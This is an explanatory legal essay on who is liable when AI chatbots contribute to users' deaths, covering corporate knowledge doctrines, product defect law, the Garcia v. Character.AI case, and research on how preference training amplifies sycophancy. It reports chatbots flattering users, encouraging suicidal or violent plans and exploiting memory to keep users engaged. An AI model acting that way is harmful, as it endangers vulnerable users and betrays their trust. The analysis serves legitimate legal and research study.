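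The Supreme Court resolved a disagreement among lower courts by holding that the power to hire and fire does not by itself make someone a managing agent. A managing agent must exercise "substantial independent authority and judgment", so that their decisions ultimately determine corporate policy. White still kept his award because Salla, who ran eight stores, met this stricter test. The court also relied on an earlier ruling that a company can't escape liability by giving someone a junior title and leaving crucial policy decisions to them.

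This could matter at an AI developer, where a researcher with no managerial title may decide how much weight to give users' approval. That decision affects every conversation the model has, so it is policy in an ordinary sense. Larkin would cite *Roby v. McKesson* (2009) in reply, in which the same court limited "corporate policy" to general principles, or rules that a company means to follow consistently over time. A standing rule on how to trade users' approval against safety would probably qualify, but a single adjustment before one launch might not.

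Even if the leader of the reward team is a managing agent, he can't have consciously disregarded the danger unless someone, such as the tester, had told him about it. But section 3294 also covers officers and managing agents who authorise or ratify wrongful conduct. So if the head of product learned of the test result a week after the launch and left the model running, the families of users who died after that would have a much better claim to punitive damages.

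### Adding the pieces together

A plaintiff with no such email might try to combine what different employees knew. The main authority is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank failed to file the reports that federal law required. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew. The federal appeals court in Boston approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide up knowledge and shouldn't be able to plead ignorance because they do.

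On that approach, Larkin knew that the model encouraged suicidal users, that the new reward favoured agreeable replies and that the launch was going ahead. But knowing these facts is different from deciding to run a risk, and many courts refuse to find a guilty state of mind by combining what different employees innocently knew. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington set aside a fraud verdict because the jury instructions had allowed jurors to do this. *Bank of New England* is also weaker support than it seems, because there was evidence that individual employees knew about both the withdrawals and the reporting rule.

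Some courts allow a plaintiff to prove a corporate state of mind without naming the person who had it. In a 2008 securities case against the telecoms company Tellabs, Judge Richard Posner imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs when it had sold none. He reasoned that someone senior must have known, even if the plaintiff couldn't say who. In *Romo v. Ford Motor Co.* (2002), a case about a fatal rollover, a California appeals court held that a jury deciding punitive damages could infer malice somewhere among the people with authority, and that a company couldn't use layers of committees to avoid liability. (The US Supreme Court later set the judgment aside because of the size of the award.) Both rulings still assume that a guilty person existed, so they help a plaintiff if Larkin's records are incomplete, but not if the records show that nobody put the facts together.

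### Why complaints name the chief executive

Federal food and drug law has a far stricter rule for executives. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a supermarket chain after inspectors found rodents in one of its warehouses. Prosecutors had to prove only that his position gave him the responsibility and power to prevent or correct the violation, not that he intended it or took part in it. This "responsible corporate officer" doctrine applies mainly to offences against public health and safety that require no proof of a guilty mind. No general statute creates such an offence for chatbots.

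The suits that name Sam Altman rely on a different rule, under which an officer is personally liable in tort for wrongs he took part in, authorised or directed, but not simply because of his job. The complaint by Adam Raine's parents therefore alleges that Altman himself brought forward the launch of GPT-4o and bypassed safety procedures. No court has decided whether that is true.

The plaintiffs also have tactical reasons to name Altman as a defendant. He is an officer, so if a jury found that he had consciously disregarded users' safety, the plaintiffs could seek punitive damages from OpenAI without any dispute over who is a managing agent. As a defendant, he must also answer written questions under oath, whereas courts often protect senior executives from testifying unless they have personal knowledge of the facts. But the claim against him personally depends on what he knew and did, and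 it would be weak if he had seen only a summary like the one at Larkin.

### Intent in the organisation's systems

Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, thinks courts often shouldn't need to find a guilty individual. Bant (2025) argues in *Rethinking Corporate Groups* that the systems, policies and practices a company actually uses show its intentions and knowledge. She calls this "systems intentionality".

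Bant explains the idea with a cook who follows a recipe. Anyone watching can tell that the cook means to bake a cake, even if a machine beats the eggs or an unwilling helper folds in the flour. If the cook claims to be baking a cake but produces pancakes, there may have been a mistake. If pancakes come out every time and the cook never changes the method, the recipe is for pancakes. Bant draws several rules from this. A company always intends to operate its system, and a court may presume that it knows the system's critical features. Missing steps and default settings also count as choices. A company that says the result was a mistake has to prove it, and its response to earlier failures is part of the evidence.

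She also applies the theory to automated systems, where she thinks it often makes little sense to look for a responsible person. On her account, OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o update would support its claim that it made a mistake. Larkin might make the same claim if nobody read the test results before one launch. If the same thing happened with its next three launches, a court could conclude that Larkin's real practice was to release models without reading the safety results.

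The theory had its first major success in the High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). The company ran an online college whose students paid their fees with government loans. It had checks to screen out people who were unsuitable or didn't realise they had enrolled. According to Melbourne Law School's *Corporate wrongdoers more likely to face justice*, the college dropped these checks when recruiters complained that they were losing money. Students ended up owing large sums for courses they never started, and the college's profits rose from $326,000 to $18.9 million.

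The court held that the college had acted unconscionably, in breach of Australian consumer law. Ashurst's *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct* notes that the regulator didn't need evidence that the decision makers wanted students to come to harm. Blake Wills, an executive at the parent company who was the college's acting chief executive for part of the period, was personally liable as an accessory because he knew the essential facts. Two of the seven judges, Michelle Gordon and James Edelman, also reasoned that the college's system showed the college had acted knowingly and intentionally.

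The extent of the theory's support is less clear. Cheong, in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, counts two more judges as supporting Gordon's reasoning and argues that English courts are already moving that way. Bant is more cautious, calling the endorsement "partial and constrained" and saying only that the other two judges arguably agreed with Gordon. Gordon and Edelman also seem to differ. Edelman referred to systems built with the authority of senior people, while Gordon accepted that a system could grow out of everyday practice. Under Edelman's version, Larkin could reply that nobody senior had approved a process in which test results went unread. Bant also acknowledges that many Australian statutes still require one person to have had the relevant state of mind. Even so, the theory may be spreading. A record at the University of Western Australia, where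 Bant works, lists an April 2026 decision, *Totoev Pty Ltd v Melbourne Water Corporation*, in which a Victorian judge approved it for a claim against a public body.

Systems intentionality works best when the company designed each step and the harm was close to the purpose of the business, as at the college. Chatbots are harder because training can produce behaviour that nobody designed, so a court can't infer the company's aims from the model's behaviour alone. Bant distinguishes the general intention to run a system from a specific intention to bring about its results. Larkin's repeated failure to read its test results would be good evidence of conscious disregard, but it wouldn't show that Larkin meant anyone to die.

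Perrier's proposal, which the previous section discussed in connection with wilful blindness, is to measure what a company knows. The score depends on how quickly the company could find a fact in its own systems, and how reliable the answer would be:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + search time ÷ reference time) × (1 − error rate)

The error rate combines mistakes in finding, summarising and checking the information. Perrier takes the score of the best method available to the company and treats the company as knowing the fact if that score passes a threshold, which depends on the legal context.

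Suppose the reference time is one hour and Larkin's internal AI search would take six minutes to find the tester's result. With error rates of 5% for finding, 2% for summarising and 3% for checking, the answer would be right about 90% of the time, and the score would be 0.82. If somebody had to spend nine hours searching old files with the same accuracy, the score would be 0.09. With a threshold of 0.7, Larkin knew about the result in the first case but not in the second.

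But nobody at Larkin looked in either case. The score measures whether a company could easily have known something, which negligence law already covers through its standard of what a reasonable company should have known. Using the score to prove actual knowledge would treat carelessness as a more serious fault. It would also give companies a reason to keep their records hard to search. Somebody would have to choose the reference time and the threshold, and those choices would decide the result in a close case. The formula also assumes that the three kinds of error are independent, but Perrier acknowledges that this won't always be true. A badly labelled test report could cause errors in the search, the summary and the check at once.

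### Can the model's behaviour stand in for intent?

An AI model is not a legal person, so it can't be sued or hold criminal intent, which can leave a gap in liability. Krook discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot on the companion app Replika that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot replied, "That's very wise," and later assured him he could do it. Krook thinks a human who said this would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The judge who sentenced Chail accepted that the chatbot's encouragement had played a part, but did not focus on Replika's liability.

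In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) propose to work around the missing intent by holding AI systems to objective standards, such as reasonable care, and making the people and companies behind them responsible for meeting those standards. Otherwise, they argue, a company could lower its legal duties by replacing an employee with a machine. Where a claim requires intent, they suggest that a court could presume the system intended the foreseeable results of its actions. The first proposal fits comfortably within negligence law. The presumption is more troubling, because if every foreseeable result counts as intended, little difference remains between negligence and intent. An intention that a court has assigned to the model is also not evidence of what anyone at Larkin wanted, so it would be a poor basis for punitive damages.

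Mukherjee and Chang use the model's behaviour as evidence about the humans involved. They would treat how an AI system pursues goals as a proxy for intent, how it predicts outcomes as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care. They would then map how the developer, the company that deployed the system and the user each contributed to the harm. They worry that blame otherwise falls on whoever was nearest to the harm. After an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

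A map like this could help a court see who controlled what. The proxy for intent is less convincing. If Larkin's model persistently tries to keep users talking, that suggests its training rewarded long conversations, or something that tends to go with them. It doesn't show whether anyone chose that reward to keep users talking or knew it had that effect, so investigators would still need the training records.

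Hilbert looks for intent in the human choices behind a model, including the user's instructions and the supervision after release. He compares a model to a die with an enormous number of sides. Someone who makes a die that can land only one way knows the result of every throw, but the maker of an ordinary die chooses only the range of results. For any particular throw of an ordinary die, Hilbert therefore treats the maker's intent as "attenuated" and the fault as recklessness or negligence.

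The analogy explains well why a company can be responsible for a reply that nobody wrote. But to choose between recklessness and negligence, Hilbert asks what each party knew or should have known about the unlikely, dangerous results. At Larkin, the tester knew and the people who changed the reward did not, so the court would still need a rule of attribution. Because fault inside an opaque model is hard to prove, Hilbert suggests that courts presume a defect when a foreseeable kind of harm occurs, unless the company proves otherwise. That would help a family win compensation, but it would do so by making proof of anyone's state of mind less important.

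California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The parties may dispute whether this applies to deaths before that date. The statute preserves other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, so Larkin can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model would do. The tester's entry in the database would be the family's best answer to that argument.

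## Product defect: liability without proof of fault

The tester's entry in the database would matter much less if the family argued that Larkin's chatbot was a defective product. Under strict liability, a company that sells a defective product must pay for the injuries the defect causes, even if it took all reasonable care. The family wouldn't have to show what the tester, the reward team or the head of product knew, or whether their knowledge counted as Larkin's. They would still have to prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused the death.

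Plaintiffs therefore tend to put strict liability first. In the *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, Adam Raine's parents start with strict liability claims over ChatGPT's design and its lack of warnings, then make negligence claims on the same two subjects. The negligence claims could still succeed if the court decides that ChatGPT isn't a product. A plaintiff who wins only on strict liability gets compensation, but punitive damages still depend on the company's state of mind.

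The California Supreme Court established the rule in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), after a piece of wood flew out of a home power tool and hit William Greenman on the head. Justice Roger Traynor reasoned that manufacturers should bear the cost of such injuries, not people who are "powerless to protect themselves".

### Three kinds of defect

Section 2 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, which Henderson and Twerski drafted for the ALI, defines three kinds of defect:

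- A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even though the maker took all possible care.
- It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks, and the product is not reasonably safe without that change.
- It is defective for failure to warn if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced its foreseeable risks, and the product is not reasonably safe without them.

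A manufacturing defect usually affects a few items, such as one cracked bottle in a batch. Users of a chatbot generally share the same model, so this kind of defect should be rare, though it could occur if a company installed a corrupted file on some of its servers. A plaintiff could try to argue that the company's behaviour policy is the intended design, so any reply that breaks the policy is a manufacturing defect. This would help the plaintiff because manufacturing defect claims don't require weighing risks against benefits. But if every copy of the model has the same harmful tendency, the complaint is really about its design.

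### How courts judge a design

In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court gave plaintiffs two ways to prove a design defect. Ray Barker was lifting timber with a high-lift loader on sloping ground when the load shifted. He jumped off, and falling timber hit him. He argued that the loader should have had stabilising arms and other safety equipment.

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product doesn't perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, the plaintiff only has to show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and drawbacks would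 have been.

The court limited the consumer expectations test in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994). Terri Soule's Camaro collided with another car, and a front wheel broke loose and crushed the floor against her feet. The court held that jurors may rely on consumer expectations only if people's everyday experience of a product tells them how safe it should be. Drivers have no such experience of how a wheel bracket should behave in a particular collision, so the jury should have weighed risks and benefits with the help of experts. (Soule kept her $1.65 million award because the court thought the mistake had made no difference.)

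The Restatement is stricter and generally requires plaintiffs to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. States differ on this requirement. Florida's Supreme Court rejected it in 2015 and kept the consumer expectations test, so courts in different states could disagree about whether the same chatbot is defective.

### Memory and the persona that never says goodbye

Memory is a good feature to try these tests on, because plaintiffs already complain about it. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o gathered intimate data about a user's worsening mental state and used it "to keep him hooked". Garcia (2025), whose son died after months of using Character.AI, testified to the US Senate about "memory that captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

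Suppose that memory accounts for one of the two deaths Larkin can expect each year, a loss of $10 million, and that users value the feature at $30 million a year. If the jury compared memory with no memory at all, Larkin would win. But suppose engineers could have built a version that stores everything except talk of self-harm. It would keep $28 million of the benefit, cost $1 million a year to run and prevent the death. Avoiding the $10 million loss would therefore take only $3 million in lost benefit and running costs, so Larkin's actual design would fail the test. Larkin's experts might reply that a chatbot with no record of a crisis can't recognise when the crisis returns. The result would depend on which alternative the jury thought workable.

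Under the consumer expectations test, the two sides would dispute how to describe the problem. The family would say that anyone who has used a chatbot knows it shouldn't use a person's despair to keep them talking. Larkin would say that no user has everyday experience of how stored memories affect a neural network, any more than Soule had of wheel brackets. Raine's parents have taken the family's approach, arguing that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

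Many adults who use a companion app expect its persona to stay with them for as long as they like, so the consumer expectations test could favour a company whose persona never ends a conversation. The parents of a 14-year-old would probably expect something else, and their view should carry weight if the company offered the app to teenagers. Under the risk-benefit test, the company could argue that cutting off a suicidal user is dangerous. But a safer app could drop the character when the user mentions suicide, give the number of a crisis line and keep talking in a plain voice.

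### How fault comes back in

The calculation about memory is very close to the Hand formula for negligence. A California design claim would still differ from a negligence claim because Larkin would have the burden of proof and the jury could judge the design with hindsight. It would therefore be no defence that nobody at Larkin had estimated the risk. The Restatement counts only foreseeable risks and leaves the burden with the plaintiff, so in a state that follows it, a strict liability claim over design is almost the same as a negligence claim.

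Failure-to-warn claims depend even more on knowledge. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), an asbestos case, the California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is strictly liable for failing to warn of a risk only if it knew of the risk or could have known of it from the best scientific knowledge available at the time. The jury considers what a reasonable company would have known and done only in a negligence claim, so a company could lose the strict liability claim even if it had sensible reasons for not warning. At Larkin, the tester's entry would show that the risk was both knowable and known.

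Judge Richard Seeborg relied on this feature of the law in April 2026, when he let the federal murder-suicide case proceed alongside its state counterpart. Stein-Erik Soelberg had killed his mother and himself, and his family alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, one of Seeborg's reasons was that failure to warn depends on the specific risks the defendants knew of, and that knowledge may differ between self-harm and harm to others. On that reasoning, internal reports about suicidal users would not be enough to show that OpenAI knew its model might contribute to a killing.

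### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The leading ruling on strict liability for a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Judge Anne Conway was ruling on motions to dismiss, so the facts were untested allegations from Megan Garcia's complaint.

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas were Google engineers who worked on a language model called LaMDA. In 2021 they wanted to release it publicly, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November and founded Character Technologies, whose app, Character.AI, offers conversations with fictional people, celebrities and characters that users create. The characters stutter, say "Uhm" and appear to type, and many insist that they are real people. Until August 2024 the app was rated for ages 12 and up.

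Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he downloaded the app in April 2023. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen, and wrote that he felt he had fallen in love with her. Some of the conversations were sexual. He became withdrawn and left his school's basketball team. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and asked the Daenerys character what would happen if he came home to her right away. The character replied, "please do my sweet king". He died by suicide soon afterwards.

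Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google. Besides strict liability, she claimed negligence, deceptive trade practices, unjust enrichment, wrongful death and intentional infliction of emotional distress. Conway allowed every claim except the last.

The defendants argued that product liability law didn't apply because Character.AI was a service. Conway noted that Florida law doesn't define a product and that courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words and images as products. But a Florida court had held in 2022 that the ride-hailing app Lyft was a product, in a suit over a design that allegedly distracted a driver. Conway likewise distinguished between design and content in Garcia's complaint. Garcia objected to what the characters had said about sex and suicide, but also to the app's failure to check users' ages, its lack of any way to exclude indecent content or report problems,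 and its characters' human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

A missing age check clearly falls on the design side of this line. A character's habit of declaring its love is much harder to classify, because the habit results from training but appears only in words. Conway did not have to decide exactly where design ends, but she counted human mannerisms as design, which suggests that a plaintiff can challenge how a chatbot talks in general, though perhaps not a particular sentence.

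On free speech, Conway thought the defendants had compared chatbots with video games and social media without explaining why a model's words express anything. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) about whether any human has made an expressive choice if a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. Conway left the issue open. It could create a problem for plaintiffs later, because evidence that staff deliberately shaped what a character would say also helps the company argue that the output expresses human choices and deserves protection.

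Conway rejected the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress without deciding whether the company had acted intentionally or recklessly. Florida law requires outrageous conduct, which typically means offensive physical contact, and Sewell interacted with the characters only through a screen. Even if the conduct had been outrageous, it was aimed at him, and his mother wasn't present.

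The negligence claim survived because the complaint made many allegations that the defendants knew of the risks. Garcia conceded that they had no physical custody or control of Sewell. She argued that the company's control over the app gave it a duty to him, but Conway noted that she cited no authority for this. Conway instead found a duty because a company that creates a general and foreseeable risk, and can control it, must either reduce the risk or ensure sufficient precautions to protect others from it.

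Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Conway let Garcia pursue Google as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that the underlying model began at Google and that the app could not have run without Google's computing services. Garcia could also claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies' wrongdoing. That claim requires actual knowledge, and even recklessness about the facts isn't enough. Google's own staff had reported dangers in LaMDA, and Conway found that this could support an inference that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. That was enough for a complaint, but a jury might have doubted the inference, because Google could have known about faults in LaMDA without knowing about faults in another company's app two years later.

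Google also argued that nobody can aid and abet a strict liability wrong, because such a wrong involves no guilty knowledge. Conway answered in a footnote that even if the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer knew of the defect, she can still prove that a helper did.

The case never reached a jury. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had reached a "mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims", as *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* reports. According to ABC17 News, the agreement covered Character.AI, its founders and Google, and the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. They didn't disclose the terms, which still needed judges' approval, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). The agreement did not cover states' suits against Character.AI.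 The case therefore produced no finding that the app was defective, that it caused Sewell's death or that anyone at either company was at fault.

### The dispute over whether a chatbot is a product

Garcia's lawyers, in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), called the decision "truly historic". Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats it as confirmation that courts are extending the reasoning of the social media cases to chatbots. Both put a lot of weight on one trial judge's ruling, which rested on untested facts and doesn't bind other courts. The ruling was still a marked change, because courts have traditionally been reluctant to treat software as a product, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains.

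In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide what to eat. The Ninth Circuit, applying California law, held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, like a compass, and suggested that software might also be a product. A chatbot that wrongly identifies a mushroom is difficult to classify because its answer is made of words, like the book, but people also use it as a tool.

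In three suits over the shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI told a federal court that ChatGPT can't be a product, much less a defective one, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Seeborg's ruling in the Soelberg case was about parallel lawsuits and did not settle whether ChatGPT is a product. The question also matters in the coordinated ChatGPT cases in San Francisco, officially titled "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases".

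California's social media litigation suggests that the families' cases there would survive a ruling that ChatGPT is not a product, but the families would have to prove that OpenAI was at fault. In October 2023, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles dismissed the strict liability claims against Meta and other platforms but let a negligence claim continue. That litigation led to the jury verdict against Meta in March 2026.

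### The European directive

European law will soon settle by statute whether software is a product. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability rules and expressly includes software. It covers AI systems and software that companies provide as an online service (Pliauskaite, 2024, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*). It applies only to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. For a chatbot that changes every few weeks, a court may have to decide whether a major update counts as a new product.

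A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This standard is closer to the consumer-expectations test than to the risk-benefit test. Courts must consider foreseeable uses, the needs of the group the product is meant for, and any ability the product has to keep learning after release. Victims can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for money the agent loses.

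The rules on evidence could make the most practical difference, because many European countries have nothing like American discovery. If the claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
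- The claimant shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused it. Another presumption seems especially relevant to AI because it applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, even after disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely for the court to presume it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Hilbert's proposal to presume a defect when a foreseeable harm occurs would go further, because the claimant wouldn't have to show that a defect was likely.

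In Europe, the bereaved family could use the chat log to make their claim against Larkin plausible and ask for the model's test results. If Larkin refused to produce them, the court would presume a defect; otherwise, the family would have the tester's entry. Larkin might then claim that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, which the directive generally accepts as a defence. The entry would defeat that defence too, because someone had discovered the defect.

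The directive leaves out claims based on fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to cover them in 2022, with its own rules on disclosure and causation, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back. The Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake", while Arba Kokalari of the centre-right said that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. One gap is harm during testing, before a company has put anything on the market. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) notes that recent incidents with AI agents have drawn attention to this gap.

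### The case against strict liability for AI

The law professor John McGinnis, quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), thinks strict liability for AI reflects "epistemological arrogance". He argues that courts see the person a system harmed but not the many people it helped, so they can't know whether making the company pay will do more good than harm. Eric Goldman wrote in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that plaintiffs' lawyers might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry", but he thought it equally possible that early wins like Garcia's would give plaintiffs false hope.

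McGinnis's argument is strongest where a company can't charge for the good it does. Suppose Larkin's chatbot talks ten people a year out of suicide and contributes to two deaths. Nobody pays Larkin for saving the ten lives. If it owes $20 million for the deaths and earns $15 million from distressed users, it will save money by blocking those users, and eight more people will die each year.

But Larkin would owe that money only if its chatbot was defective. Under the risk-benefit test, its lawyers could present the ten lives saved as a benefit of the design, and would probably win if no safer design could have kept that benefit. McGinnis's objection therefore applies better to a rule that makes companies pay for every harm, or to the consumer expectations test, under which jurors don't weigh benefits. He could answer that the bereaved family will be in the courtroom but the ten survivors won't.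 That is a problem, although Larkin is better placed than anyone to measure how many people its chatbot helps.

Supporters of strict liability also have an economic argument, which Steven Shavell developed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Under negligence law, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no financial reason to ask how widely it should offer a risky service. Strict liability gives it a reason by making it pay for those accidents. The argument supports strict liability where the harms a company doesn't pay for are larger than the benefits it isn't paid for, and McGinnis's argument applies where they are smaller. For chatbots, nobody has good figures on either.

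A family that sues usually can't see the company's training records or test results, so a careless company may escape a negligence claim because nobody can prove what happened inside it. A rule that depends on the product instead of the company's conduct reduces that advantage and gives the company less reason to avoid learning about risks.

The Dutch Green politician Kim van Sparrentak told the European Parliament that when a phone charger explodes, "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages". The comparison illustrates the principle that a new technology shouldn't excuse its maker, but it is less useful on the question of proof. A charger explodes without the owner doing anything to cause it, whereas a chatbot's reply depends partly on what the user typed, and in a suicide the user carries out the final act. A family suing under strict liability doesn't have to prove what the company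 knew, but must still prove that the chatbot's design contributed to the death of someone who may already have been ill.

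## Was the behaviour designed in, or a side effect of training?

A family suing over a defective product can leave open why the chatbot behaved as it did, unless they also want to prove recklessness or win punitive damages. To those claims, the company will probably respond that nobody wanted the behaviour and that it emerged from training. That is often true, but a company that had wanted the behaviour would have good reason to say the same.

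Suppose Larkin's chatbot has a habit of telling distressed users that their families don't understand them. The habit could have any of four origins.

| Origin | What happened at Larkin | What a technical investigator would expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Someone told the model to do it | A line in the system prompt, or example responses and grading rules that ask for the behaviour. Without them, it fades |
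| Accepted as the price of another goal | Staff wanted longer conversations and expected this side effect | No request for the behaviour, but a reward for something that goes with it, and tests before launch in which both rose together |
| Known and left unfixed | Staff discovered the habit later and left the model running | Complaints or test results, followed by new versions with the same prompt and rewards, and perhaps a fix that nobody released |
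| Unforeseen | Nobody expected the habit or noticed it | No request and no test for the behaviour, then a hurried change once someone reports it |

An instruction shows that somebody wanted the behaviour, but not that they wanted the injury. If staff accepted the behaviour to get something else they wanted, or found it and did nothing, the parties will argue about recklessness and conscious disregard, and the outcome will depend largely on how much danger staff saw. If nobody foresaw the behaviour, the parties will argue about negligence. The answer can also change over time. If the behaviour surprised everyone in March, but staff read the complaints in April and did nothing, it has become a behaviour that Larkin knew about and left unfixed.

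### How approval becomes flattery

Sycophancy is the best-studied behaviour that a company can produce without asking for it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the mechanism mathematically. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of replies supply the reward.)

First, raters see two replies to the same message and choose the better one. When the message contains a false belief, some raters choose the reply that agrees with it, perhaps because agreement feels kinder or because they share the belief. The developer then trains a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives every reply a score, and the gap between two scores reflects how often raters would prefer one to the other. If raters tend to prefer agreement, replies that agree with the user get higher scores. Finally, the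 developer trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies without drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

In the simplest case, every agreeing reply earns one score and every correcting reply earns another. The effect of training is then:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × score gap)

β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose Larkin's raters prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time when the user is wrong. The score gap is then the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. If the chatbot agreed with 30% of false beliefs before this training, it will agree with 39% afterwards when β is 1 and 76% when β is 5. The raters had only a mild preference, and nobody told the chatbot to flatter users.

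Shapira and her or his co-authors' model is an idealisation, so they also tested real reward models.

For each question containing a wrong hint, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 replies that agreed with the hint and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When a chatbot wrote several replies and kept the one with the highest score, it became more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the rest. Training on approval therefore won't necessarily make a model flatter people, but a developer can run this kind of test before training to find out whether it will.

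Researchers disagree about how much preference training contributes to sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from text and example responses, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On a test of personal advice, one model's score had already risen from 41% to 77% by the time it had learned from example responses.

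Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may matter more than what users like, a finding that would help plaintiffs. But they acknowledge that many of the example responses in that data were written by larger models that developers had already trained on preferences. A tendency to agree could have entered the data that way.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces sycophantic agreement in OLMo 3, one of the models Yang's team tested, to the preference stage of training. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models and separated two behaviours. Even models that had only learned from text shifted towards an answer suggested in the question,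 and a professor's suggestion moved them more than an unreliable person's. But those models rarely dropped a correct answer because the user objected, and every version with later training dropped correct answers more often. An expert witness should say which behaviour the conversation in the case resembles. A chatbot that gives way to a user's despair over several hours looks more like one that drops its answer under pressure.

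*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, counts agreement as a fault only where the user needed correcting. In three public collections of human ratings, people preferred the more agreeable reply by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, often where agreement was appropriate. This preference depended heavily on who the raters were. When a user made an invalid moral claim, visitors to the open website Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 points, while annotators recruited across five countries slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

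Developers can also have another model grade the replies. The Meta team trained a small model under grading rules that emphasised values that seemed likely to cause trouble, such as supportiveness and empathy. This model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than one trained under rules that played those values down. The effect is modest, but grading rules are written documents that somebody approved. A plaintiff could ask whether anyone checked the effect of a rule to reward empathy, even though it isn't an instruction to flatter.

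The largest effect Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured came after training. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven points across 14 models. If something similar happened at Larkin, the cause would lie partly with the team that built the memory feature, and searching the training records would not reveal it.

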